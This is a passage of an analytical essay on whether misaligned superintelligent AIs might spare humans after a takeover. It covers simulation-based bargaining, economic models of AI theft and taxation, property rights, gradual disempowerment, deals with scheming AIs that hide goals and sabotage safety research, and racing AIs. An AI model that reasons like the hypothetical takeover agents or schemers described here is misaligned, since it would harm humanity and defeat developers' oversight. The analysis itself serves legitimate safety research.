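Soares had already written an essay, "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things", in reply to people who hoped that a sufficiently rational AI would automatically cooperate with humans. He argued that such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. If the other side will cooperate regardless, it takes the benefit and gives nothing back. People who release an AI they don't understand are cooperating regardless, because they would have released a treacherous one too. To strike a real bargain, they would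 have to distinguish an AI that would keep its word from one that only appeared trustworthy. Soares thinks that anyone who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

This is a strong argument against a deal with present-day humans, but Matolcsi's payers are their distant descendants, who would have friendly superintelligences to inspect the AI for them. Soares doubts that there are enough of these payers. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split history into branches that all exist. Giving humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival need not mean thinking that it survives in 20 per cent of branches, because the outcome may be the same in nearly all of them and we just don't know which outcome it is. If survival required 75 even-odds quantum events to go humanity's way, it would survive in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about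 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave away all their matter, they could barely buy the others a single star.

Matolcsi and another commenter replied that tiny accidents decide who is born and who falls ill. If one researcher's career lowers the risk of disaster by one part in 10 billion, then the few chance events that led to that researcher's birth changed the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, but his best guess was that they would not be enough starting from today if Earth is doomed.

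Branches that split off long ago contain more survivors, but those survivors are different people, with many other lost worlds to think about. Soares also suspects that they might simulate the dead instead of paying an AI to spare them, since that could be easier, in which case people here would still die. He originally argued too that the rescuers could not tell the civilisations that had really existed from those that only might have. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he withdrew this argument and granted that a fair number of aliens might pay because of a binding agreement and not just on a whim.

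### Comparing the payment with the cost

Suppose an AI sees a 10 per cent chance it is in a test, and expects 100 real galaxies if it passes. If its world is real, it will lose three galaxies by delaying a year for humans. It gains 0.1 × 100 = 10 galaxies on average by sparing them and loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it spares them. With Turchin's 0.5 per cent, it would gain only half a galaxy and lose almost three, so it would kill them. A reward of ten planets would be too small in either case. Matolcsi recognises this, and says simulators should find out how much an AI expects to lose from delay and promise it considerably more.

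It might seem that they could also run more tests, to convince the AI that it was probably in one. But more tests mean less money for each. Let *q* be the chance that a civilisation like ours aligns its AI, *N* the number of tests it then runs, *R* the reward in each and *C* what a real AI loses by sparing humans. An AI that wants as many galaxies as possible will spare them if

q × N × R > (1 − q) × C

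Since N × R is the simulators' whole budget *B*, this is the same as

B > C × (1 − q) ÷ q

The number of tests has dropped out of the formula, which is why Soares says it doesn't affect the result. The table applies the formula to a year's delay and to a meaningful share of 1 per cent, assuming an endowment of 20 billion galaxies.

| Chance of aligning AI | Budget to offset a year's delay | Budget to buy humans 1% of everything |
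|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 galaxies | 200 million galaxies, or 1% of everything |
| 10% | 27 galaxies | 1.8 billion galaxies, or 9% |
| One in a million | 3 million galaxies, or 0.015% | 10,000 times everything |
| One in a billion | 3 billion galaxies, or 15% | 10 million times everything |
| One in 2⁷⁵ | 6 trillion times everything | Far more still |

Matolcsi thinks a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources would be easy to raise, because enough people want to protect their friends and families. That is 2,000 galaxies, enough to offset a year's delay if the chance of aligning AI is at least about 1 in 700. But a small group of volunteers could not raise enough to secure a 1 per cent share, even at the best odds in the table.

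His lower price for uploads could backfire by leading the AI to upload people it would otherwise have kept in their bodies. At 10 per cent odds, suppose the simulators pay their full budget for living humans and a fifth of it for uploads, as in his price list, and that uploading everyone takes two days instead of a year. A budget of one galaxy is then enough to get people uploaded, but the AI keeps them in their bodies only if the budget reaches about 34 galaxies. If uploads earned it nothing, 27 would be enough.

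Other bidders could make human survival more or less likely. If many kind civilisations contribute, humans don't need to have been likely to succeed themselves. One commenter guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that even a thousandth would probably be enough to prevent the worst slaughter. These civilisations would have other doomed species to save, but that matters only if the victims greatly outnumber the rescuers. They could also be outbid. In an example from Soares, another AI offers to make two planets' worth of paperclips for every planet that the paperclip maximiser turns into staples. If the offer had no limit, each galaxy would be worth twice as much to the paperclip maximiser, and the 27 galaxies in the table would become 54.

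The people offering the deal also have to want it. Someone with linear values would not give up 27 galaxies to save one planet elsewhere. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make even an equal swap a bad deal. Matolcsi answers that only some people need to disagree. He intends to honour the deal, but he worries that after a million years of safety he might no longer see why he should, so he wants to commit himself now. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his future money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. If the AI saw only an even chance that the deal would be honoured, the necessary budget would double again.

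### How the AI reasons about the offer

The formula describes an AI that adds up gains and losses across every situation it might be in. Real AIs might reason differently, and the offer would then have to take a different form.

An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only what its own choice will cause. It can respond to a test, because sparing humans in the test causes the reward. Once it is certain that its world is real, it has nothing more to gain from sparing them, so Matolcsi wants it to commit to doing so before then. It would ignore a payment that distant people made only because they had predicted its behaviour.

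Under updateless decision theory, an AI chooses the policy that would have looked best before it knew which situation it was in, and keeps to it afterwards. It could accept a deal based on prediction alone, and would go on sparing humans even after proving it was in the real world. Several commenters therefore thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication. Matolcsi wants to run them anyway, in case the first AI to take over is less sophisticated. An AI that gave more weight to the probability of a test than to the total number of planets offered might respond better to a million tests offering 10 planets each than to a single test offering 10 million.

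But others could manipulate an AI like that. One commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, and reward its younger selves for ruthlessness. If it had been very likely to win, its simulations could outnumber those of humanity's descendants. This might sway an AI that only counts simulations, but it shouldn't sway one that counts paperclips across all worlds, because the victorious AI would have made those paperclips anyway.

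An AI might also refuse on principle to give in to threats, since agents who never give in are less worth threatening. Nelson's plan to switch off disobedient AIs and Turchin's request that friendly AIs punish them could both fail for this reason. Matolcsi offers rewards instead, and would let even a disobedient AI go on running, partly so that his offer doesn't count as a threat. None of these proposals would work if the AI dismissed the argument about simulations altogether. Matolcsi doubts that such an unreflective AI could take over the world, but he admits that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up a real planet because of such an argument.

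Humans might get far more than survival from an AI that wanted only to stay alive or to finish some limited task. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI what it wanted if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity and kept a little protected space for itself. If it merely spared humans, he would give it a 50 per cent chance of living, and if it harmed them needlessly, at most 25 per cent. The AI would give up almost nothing it cared about by handing over the universe. But it might instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy survive. Matolcsi says he doesn't know which it would choose.

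## Checking whether trade, law or property would protect humans

Humans might not need an AI to be kind, or someone in another galaxy to reward it for sparing them, if they had something to sell. Trade and laws that protect property help weak people all over the world live safely beside strong ones, even when the strong aren't fond of them.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

The best-known reason to expect trade is the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

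| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Both countries therefore save time by trading at a price of two buns per hot dog, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

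The calculation compares trade only with no trade and leaves out theft, so it doesn't show that AIs (Freedonia) would always do better with humans (Sylvania) around. Freedonia saves one hour in 26 by trading. If it could seize Sylvania's land instead, and the extra land cut its own working time by 10 per cent, it would need only 23.4 hours and would have no further use for the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of North America, where land could be worth more to the settlers than the labour of the Native Americans who lived on it.

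Ricardo's law also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can live on what it earns. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. Feeding eight billion people and covering their present energy use would take 180 trillion watts, or 22,500 watts each, most of it light for growing food. An AI that wanted only their work would support them only if it had no better use for that energy. Under Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical figures for digital minds, a person would be the better use only by achieving more in a month than a digital mind could in ten years.

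The example also treats the number of workers as fixed. Freedonia leaves some of the hot dog making to Sylvania because its own people have limited working hours. An AI that was short of workers could build more, and it might use energy and metal that humans were using to do so.

### Thompson's four models

Economists have worked out several ways weak people can restrain rulers and bandits, and *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies them to AI. The AI in the paper's models gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Humans are in a weaker position in each successive model.

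| Situation | The AI's payoffs, best first | Condition that protects humans |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Unpunished theft *S*, trade *E*, punished theft −*P* | *C* < *H* |
| Humans can flee to rival AIs | Theft *S*, skimming *T*, what it gets once people have fled *s*, trade *E* | δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* |
| One AI rules and nobody can flee | Theft *S*, taxation *T*, later thefts from a ruined population *s*, trade *E* | δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* |
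| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Theft of a surplus *S*, trade *E*, ignoring humans *I*, theft from people with almost nothing *s* | β ≥ *I* ÷ *E* |

In the first model, the AI chooses whether to trade or steal, and humans then choose whether to punish it. Humans do best if it trades. If it steals, they lose *H* by doing nothing, or spend *C* on recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, for example by cutting off its electricity. They will punish it only if *C* is less than *H*, in which case an AI that foresees the punishment will trade. If *C* is greater than *H*, the threat of punishment won't deter the AI, and after a takeover humans couldn't punish it at all.

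The second model has several equally strong AIs, each with its own territory. The local AI could take all the zinc, but people would respond by moving their mines to a rival's territory. It may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Let δ be the value today of one unit of resources a period from now, so that a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Skimming forever is worth

T ÷ (1 − δ)

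and stealing everything once, then making do with what remains, is worth

S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

Setting the first at least equal to the second gives the condition in the table. With invented values of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*, the AI skims if δ is at least two-thirds. Humans lose least if the AI skims, more if they flee, and most if they stay with an AI that steals from them. For humans to have somewhere to flee to, at least one rival must take less than the local AI, and the AIs must not collude.

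In the third model, nobody can flee. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. People who lose everything have no reason to keep producing, so the autocrat gets more in the long run by taxing them. The condition is the same as before, except that *T* is now the tax. Thompson expects an AI to meet it because an AI with backups has no natural lifespan, which gives it reason to be patient. He thinks the AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax so that humans would invest more. Some safety researchers hope to make AIs safer by having them care only about the short term, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more destructive.

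He accepts that the third model also describes slavery. An AI that owned people would keep them alive on the same terms as livestock, giving them food, medical care and education only as far as this raised their output.

In the last model, the AI can't expect future taxes, so it has no such reason to hold back from stealing. Humans move first and can produce only what they need to live. That leaves the AI almost nothing to steal, so it must pay in advance if it wants more zinc. Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If trade is worth 60 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 50, the AI pays in advance as long as β, the value today of a unit delivered after the wait, is at least 0.83. Humans then get their best result. A less patient AI ignores them, and they live in poverty but keep what they have.

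### When the land is worth more than the work

Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. But his last three models also assume that human output is worth more to the AI than the land, energy and metal that humans use. He defends this assumption in a footnote, again by appealing to comparative advantage. A superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, such as interstellar engineering, and could leave the mining to humans. This argument is reasonable while computers and robots are scarce, but much less so once the AI can build as many as it likes.

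The difference becomes clear if the ruling AI in the third model has one more option. Suppose it can spend *K* once to replace humans with machines, which then produce *R* in each period from the same mines. Replacing humans pays if

(R − T) ÷ (1 − δ) > K

If the tax stays at 40, *R* is 50 and *K* is 200, an AI with a δ of 0.9 gains 100 by replacing humans. That is less than *K*, so it keeps taxing them. At a δ of 0.99 it gains 1,000, so it replaces them. Patience protected humans in Thompson's version, but here it makes the AI more willing to get rid of them, because a patient AI puts more weight on the extra output it would get in the future.

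The payment-in-advance model has the same weakness. People who produce only what they need have no stockpile of zinc to steal, but they still live on top of the ore. An AI that can mine the ore itself doesn't have to wait for them to dig it up.

Thompson expects an AI that needs nothing from humans to have little reason to steal, and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. His reasoning applies to an AI with no interest in zinc. An AI that wanted the zinc but didn't need the miners would be far more dangerous, and could take both the zinc and the payment.

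Human labour would probably be most useful to an AI at the start of the industrial expansion, when people still ran most of the mines, ports and power stations. Killing them then would set the AI back. This would give humans some protection during a dangerous period, when Earth's resources are also most valuable to the AI, but only until it had enough robots. Later, an AI with the Sun's whole output would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. For trade to protect humans, their work would still have to be worth at least as much to the AI as that sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77, which is possible only if he can't get the same cookie for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something that a superintelligence couldn't make better with the same sunlight. The most likely candidates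 are things that are valuable because a human made them, but an AI that wanted those would already care about humans in some way.

### Why AIs might respect human property

Property can protect people who produce nothing. A retired shareholder, for example, still owns her shares even though she does no work for the company. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett likens future humans to a landowning aristocracy, living on rents from a much more productive population of AIs. His earlier essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, suggests giving AIs that ask for autonomy many of the rights of adult humans, including the right to own themselves and make contracts. These AIs would then have a place in the legal system and less reason to fight it.

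*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. An AI that can't own anything or enforce agreements has little to gain from peace. The paper proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which companies already have. AIs and humans could then build up a long series of small exchanges that both would lose by fighting. A right not to suffer needless harm, such as some animals have, would do little to help because it wouldn't let AIs and humans trade.

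That argument depends on AIs wanting to buy human labour, as Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights*. His own version is meant to work even after human labour has become worthless. He asks why the other 49 American states don't confiscate Alaska's private and state-owned wealth, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that every other owner would then fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. Russia's economy was damaged in this way after 1918, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops, and Lenin backed down within a few years. AIs with their own savings and trading partners would have the same reason to leave human property alone. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that they would also have a reason to help humans stop any AI that tried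 to seize everything.

How much protection this gives depends on how much humans own. Let *h* be the human share of all resources, and let *p* be the chance that confiscating it would eventually cost the AIs everything, by destroying their trust in one another's property. AIs with linear values get 1 − *h* if they respect human titles and 1 − *p* on average if they don't, so they respect them if

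p > h

Preserving a living Earth might delay a patient AI civilisation by four years, losing it about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the endowment. A one-in-a-billion risk of ruin from dispossessing humans would justify that loss. Honouring a human claim to 1 per cent of everything would be worthwhile only if that risk were above 1 per cent. The property argument is therefore far stronger for minimal provision than for a meaningful share. Even for minimal provision it is not decisive, because AIs might see an equally tiny risk in leaving humans alone, such as the risk that humans would build a rival.

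### Where a line between AIs and humans might hold

Assadi identifies three situations in which AIs could drop human property rights without endangering their own. There might be only one AI that matters, which would have no other owners to alarm. AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property. Or they might agree to respect property only when an AI owns it.

A single AI could become dominant if AIs improved their own software so quickly that one got far ahead of everyone else. Assadi puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because AIs would have to achieve it without many new chips or much new outside data. This is a personal estimate, based on data he calls extremely noisy. He also doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because even rational parties keep secrets and can't always commit to future actions, and neural networks are too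 opaque for AIs to prove their intentions by showing each other their code.

A system in which only AIs hold property is harder to rule out. Assadi replies that people at very different levels of sophistication usually respect each other's property, as Amazon does with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Conquerors have seldom taken everything. Britain did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses there kept their lands until 1948. He regards the expulsion of the Cherokees under President Andrew Jackson as a mistake, because it broke treaties and made other tribes less willing to negotiate. His clearest example of rational total confiscation is 19th-century Tasmania, where the settlers met a people with very simple technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He infers that humans would be safest if many different AIs joined the human economy gradually, and least safe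 if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly.

The Cherokee case weakens his argument more than he admits. American settlers kept buying, selling and inheriting land securely after the Cherokees had lost theirs. A society can evidently take everything from one group without wrecking its own property system, as long as everyone can tell who belongs to the group, and AIs could easily tell which owners were biological humans.

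Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* (January 2026) argues more broadly against the idea that human property titles will last. It responds to people who expect to be able to exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. Lermen describes property rights as entries in government databases that hold only because somebody with power enforces them. The Aztecs were rich, for example, but the Spanish took their gold. Similarly, a chief executive with a superintelligence aligned to him would be unlikely to resign just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him. Lermen accepts that several misaligned AIs might respect one another's property, but he sees no reason for them to extend this to humans. Even an AI that scrupulously obeyed human law could persuade people to sign away everything they owned.

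The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the essay names as perhaps sharing the view it attacks, replied that property might survive if AI companies succeed in training their models to follow written specifications, as they already try to do. A superintelligence might then still serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, and today's economy would grow into the new one because nobody had time to replace it. But he agreed that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". Another commenter pointed out that new technology often brings new rulers, as when industrialists displaced the landed aristocracy. This is a problem for Barnett's analogy, which compares humans to the aristocrats.

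Lermen and Alexander therefore agree about misaligned AI, and Assadi disagrees with both. He thinks that even a paperclip maximiser would work, save and buy its paperclips if it had no hope of winning a revolution alone. The three disagree mostly about whether AIs that could easily defeat humans would still depend on rules inherited from humans. Lermen also doubts that a kind AI would preserve human property titles, since it would have no particular reason to keep whatever distribution of wealth existed when it gained power. But a kind AI could still provide for people regardless of what shares they owned.

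### Losing control without losing ownership

Humans might keep legal title to their property but lose any power to defend or use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how this could happen without AIs coordinating to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reliably only because they couldn't run without human participation. Companies have an incentive to replace their workers with AIs, and can then use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. Better tools for shaping opinion could also make it harder for people to organise against these changes. Aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would not be enough to stop the process, since an obedient AI can help a company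 lobby or a government ignore its voters.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers and governments still needed people, humans would keep some influence. But an AI civilisation that settles other galaxies presumably no longer needs human workers, so the assumption is natural here.

Humans who own companies run by AIs may have little control over them, even at the start. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that such an owner might let a successful AI pursue its own goals with some of the company's assets, as a kind of salary. The owner would still hold the shares, but the AI would understand the business far better and would be building up its own resources.

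Giving AIs legal rights could also speed up the loss of control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They become the world's main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of the electorate, with little power even if they vote together. In Moravec's forecast, only humans can vote, which avoids this problem. But AIs that owned most of the economy would have good reason to want a say in how it was taxed, and would be well placed to get one. A legislature that answered to AIs could then legally tax away human property.

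Competition for energy, land and minerals might end the arrangement more abruptly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that in such a conflict, a capable AI might ignore human property rights, take over all physical capital and set human incomes at whatever level it chose, possibly zero. The paper's proposals for sharing wealth assume this doesn't happen, since taxes and dividends can divide wealth among humans only while humans have some power to collect them.

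Humans could start with a large share of all wealth and lose it by spending. Suppose they begin with 99 per cent and AIs with 1 per cent, and both earn the same return. If humans spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year and AIs reinvest everything, the ratio of human to AI wealth halves about every 34 years. Humans would own roughly 9 per cent of the total after 340 years and a hundredth of 1 per cent after 680. They could avoid this by spending a much smaller fraction as they grew richer, which should be easy for people wealthy enough to own a star. But every generation would have to be as careful, and their AI advisers would have to be honest.

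Even then, legal title to a distant galaxy is useful only to the extent that it can be enforced, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that news of a conquest might not reach neighbouring galaxies for millions of years.

### Deals while humans still have power

Humans have the most to offer before any AI can defeat them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargaining then with "schemers", misaligned AIs that hide their goals and work strategically against their developers. It describes a schemer in March 2028 that is too weak to take over. The schemer has poor prospects because its developer will soon replace it with a stronger model, which may want something quite different. The schemer could agree to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws, in return for resources to use later. Humans can negotiate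 with it openly, whereas the stronger model doesn't exist yet.

Redwood Research counts an AI as early if it has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Let *x* be that chance, *y* the share of the future that humans promise, and *c* the chance that the AI thinks they will pay. An AI with linear values, which expects nothing else if it accepts, will take the deal if

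c × y > x

If an AI valued every extra unit of resources equally, and had a 1 per cent chance of winning everything and an even chance of being paid for cooperating, it would want a promise of more than 2 per cent of everything to cooperate. An AI with satiable values, which a limited amount of resources could satisfy, would settle for far less. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be risk-averse in this way, so that they would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average.

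If such a deal helped humans to stay in control, they could give up 2 per cent and keep the other 98. Early deals could protect a meaningful share, which trade with a finished superintelligence almost certainly could not. But humans have to make them in time. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares some of these deals to house insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.

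The AI would also have to believe the offer. Developers routinely deceive AIs to see how they behave, and they control much of what an AI sees, so an AI might mistake a real offer for another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests an "honesty string", a phrase that a company promises to use only when it is telling the truth. The company would announce the phrase so that models learned about it in training, and would normally filter it out of outsiders' messages to prevent misuse. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* favours adopting such rules early. A company with a long record of keeping them would be easier to trust than one that adopted them only when it needed an AI's help.

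An AI can't currently sue a company that refuses to pay it, because it isn't a legal person. Redwood Research therefore proposes a foundation whose trustees would have a duty to represent the AI's interests. The developer would pay the foundation, which would invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* also requires the AI to intend to spend the resources in an acceptable way. Delaying most of the payment gives the AI a reason to want humans to stay in charge, since a successor that took over might not honour the debt. But the AI must also trust people to stay honest for years after it can no longer help or harm them.

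No company can credibly promise an AI a percentage of the universe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that even everyone alive today couldn't together commit the resources of the far future, and a commenter adds that governments would strongly disapprove of private negotiations with a hostile AI. The essay therefore favours smaller deals that are much easier to believe because both sides can check them quickly, such as immediate payment for evidence that an AI has been hiding its abilities. These deals would protect humans only indirectly, by giving developers the evidence they needed to make the next model safer.

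It is also unclear who the other party to a deal would be. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a deal covers only a single exchange with a model, and whether models want anything at all. A model that makes a promise in one conversation will normally have no record of it in the next. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement, or adding a summary to its later instructions, but doesn't claim to know that either would work.

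Humans might have only a very short time to bargain with AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a future model, Claude 6, that Anthropic can at first control so well that the company doesn't need to pay for its cooperation. After one sudden jump in ability, the model or its successor is so powerful that an offer of $100 billion doesn't interest it.

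## Testing the answer against a race between AIs

A lone AI that slows down to spare humans loses galaxies only to the expansion of the universe, at a rate of about one part in 67 billion of its endowment per month. If it had a rival, the rival could take far more than that in a month.

### What a month's delay does to a competitor

Suppose two AIs start with industries of equal size, and each industry doubles in every period *T*. One AI slows down to protect humans and falls behind by a time *d*. After a time *t*, the faster AI's industry has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and the slower AI's by 2^((t − d)/T). Dividing the slower AI's industry by the total gives its share:

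share = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(d/T))

The time *t* cancels out, so the slower AI never catches up. The table applies the formula to the delays estimated earlier for uploading everyone (two days) and for moving people into shelters (a month to a year).

| Time each industry takes to double | Share after a two-day delay | Share after a month | Share after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 49.9% | 49% | 33% |
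| A month | 49% | 33% | 0.02% |
| A week | 45% | 5% | Practically nothing |

If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month ends up with a third of everything instead of half. It loses about ten billion times as much as a lone AI would lose from the same pause.

A small motivation to spare humans therefore makes very little difference in a close race. A patient AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans could wait five and a half years if it had no rivals, but only about eight thousandths of a second if it had one equal rival and a doubling time of a month.

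Faster growth might shorten the delay needed to preserve Earth, but that wouldn't necessarily help the AI that accepted the delay. If it moved the growth that would overheat Earth into space and fell seven doublings behind a rival as a result, its share would be 1 ÷ (1 + 2⁷), or 0.8 per cent, whether each doubling took a year or a week.

The formula assumes that both industries grow exponentially at the same rate until the AIs run out of unclaimed resources, and that each AI ends up with resources in proportion to the size of its industry. It also assumes that the AIs don't trade, steal or fight. If larger industries grew faster, the gap would widen. If each AI had its own protected territory to fill, the one that was behind would eventually catch up.

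The loss from pausing also depends on the equal start. An AI that was already 30 doublings ahead could pause for one doubling time and lose only about a billionth of the total. With equal starts, the loss grows with the number of rivals. The same pause would lose an AI a third of what it would otherwise have had if it had one rival, and nearly half if it had nine.

### How a conflict could kill people whom no AI wants dead

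In his comments under Soares's post, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He argued that AIs as a group gain almost nothing by expanding a couple of days sooner, but one AI might get a much larger share by being a couple of days ahead of the others. An AI might also take resources from humans to win a war.

The formula supports this only if growth is extremely fast. A two-day lead would give the faster AI 55 per cent if industry doubled every week, and 80 per cent if it doubled every day. But in a war, a small lead could matter much more than it does in the formula, because the winner might take the loser's industry.

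Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and he attributed the disagreement to different views of how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race would end quickly and leave the winner without rivals. A faint wish to spare humans could then be enough, though Soares doubts that the winner would have one.

Greenblatt is fairly optimistic about small motivations, but his notes for Redwood Research make an exception for an industrial race in which the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by keeping humans alive. He adds that a fast expansion will happen even if only some AIs want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

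One considerate AI might not be enough to stop the Earth from overheating. If it moved its own factories into space but its rival kept building on Earth, the oceans would still boil, and the considerate AI would have given up most of its share without saving the planet. It would do better to build shelters for humans, which wouldn't need its rival's cooperation as long as the rival didn't attack them.

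Assadi's argument that human property would be safest among many AIs therefore works only if those AIs aren't racing. If each were trying to double its industry before the others, their waste heat could kill people without any AI deciding to take human property.

A race greatly increases how much an AI loses by delaying, but not how much it loses by giving up sunlight. An AI that owned half of a finished Dyson swarm would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its light, even if an equally strong rival owned the other half. If humans survived the AIs' early growth on Earth, continued competition would therefore give the AIs little reason to kill them, unless it turned into war.

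### Hanson's frontier

Competition could continue for billions of years as the AIs spread between stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled how this competition might shape the colonists. In his model, a ship called a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and founds a colony, which builds up resources and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it.

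Let *R* be the resources that a colony has gathered by the time it launches, *C* what it spends on each seed, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Leaving aside the launch facility, the number of surviving seeds per colony is

G = R ÷ (C × A)

If *G* were greater than 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little further and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would form a new leading edge. This would continue until *G* fell to 1, when the seeds launched from each oasis would found one new colony on average. The colonists in front would then be travelling at the highest sustainable average speed.

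A colony at that edge has no resources to spare. If a line of colonies used a tenth of its resources for anything except seeds, each generation would be only 90 per cent as large as the one before. After 50 generations, only half a per cent of the line would remain at the front.

Colonies would also put enormous resources into making seeds tougher. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same for every light year travelled and only one seed in a trillion survives. Making seeds tough enough to halve that risk would raise the survival rate to one in a million, so a colony would be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each of the tougher seeds.

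Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves thick trunks mostly intact. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting societies. They ignore resources that take too long to exploit, so a few pockets of resources may survive in large, quiet regions. He developed the model partly to explain how our Solar System could look untouched even if alien colonists had passed through the area long ago.

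This kind of selection threatens humans' chance of a meaningful share of resources more than it threatens their survival. A line of colonies that each had to reserve 1 per cent of their resources for humans would fall steadily behind lines that reserved nothing. But keeping people alive on Earth uses only resources on and around Earth, so a colony a billion light years away contributes nothing. Humans might also inherit some of the slow-burning resources that the first colonists left behind, though Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of colonists with different preferences could come later and use them.

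His result depends on colonists having varied or changeable values, being free to act on them, and competing long enough for selection to take effect. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that probes flying directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations, which leaves selection much less time to work. Olson sees no fundamental barrier to protecting a probe's instructions from random mutation. If both are right, the AIs at the frontier might still have much the same values as those that set out.

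Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of personalities at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biological creatures coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe, but AIs that set out from one solar system might be able to agree on what all their colonies will do.

### Racing first and spending later

In a 2025 talk about whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In the first, everyone races even though everyone would prefer to go slower. In the second, some values give their holders an advantage in the race, so those holders have no reason to stop.

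An agreement can solve the first problem. If two AIs both pause for a month, each still gets half of everything and loses only what a lone AI would lose. A weak wish to spare humans could then be enough again. AIs might also agree to pause to avoid wasting resources, but they would need another reason to use the pause to protect people. If only one AI cared about humans, it could offer the other a little territory in return for its cooperation. The AIs would also need rules that both could check and enforce.

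Even without an agreement, an AI with unusual values might not be at a disadvantage. Carlsmith describes Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", under which an agent with good values can copy whatever its competitors do. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would then gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually used them.

An AI that planned to give humans some galaxies could send its probes with instructions to race first and set the galaxies aside later. Suppose these instructions added a millionth to the mass of a probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light. With the same launch energy, the probe would be about two parts in ten million slower, and after a billion light years it would be roughly 200 light years behind a probe without the instructions. That delay could lose a very close race, but ordinary differences in launch dates and routes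 might matter more.

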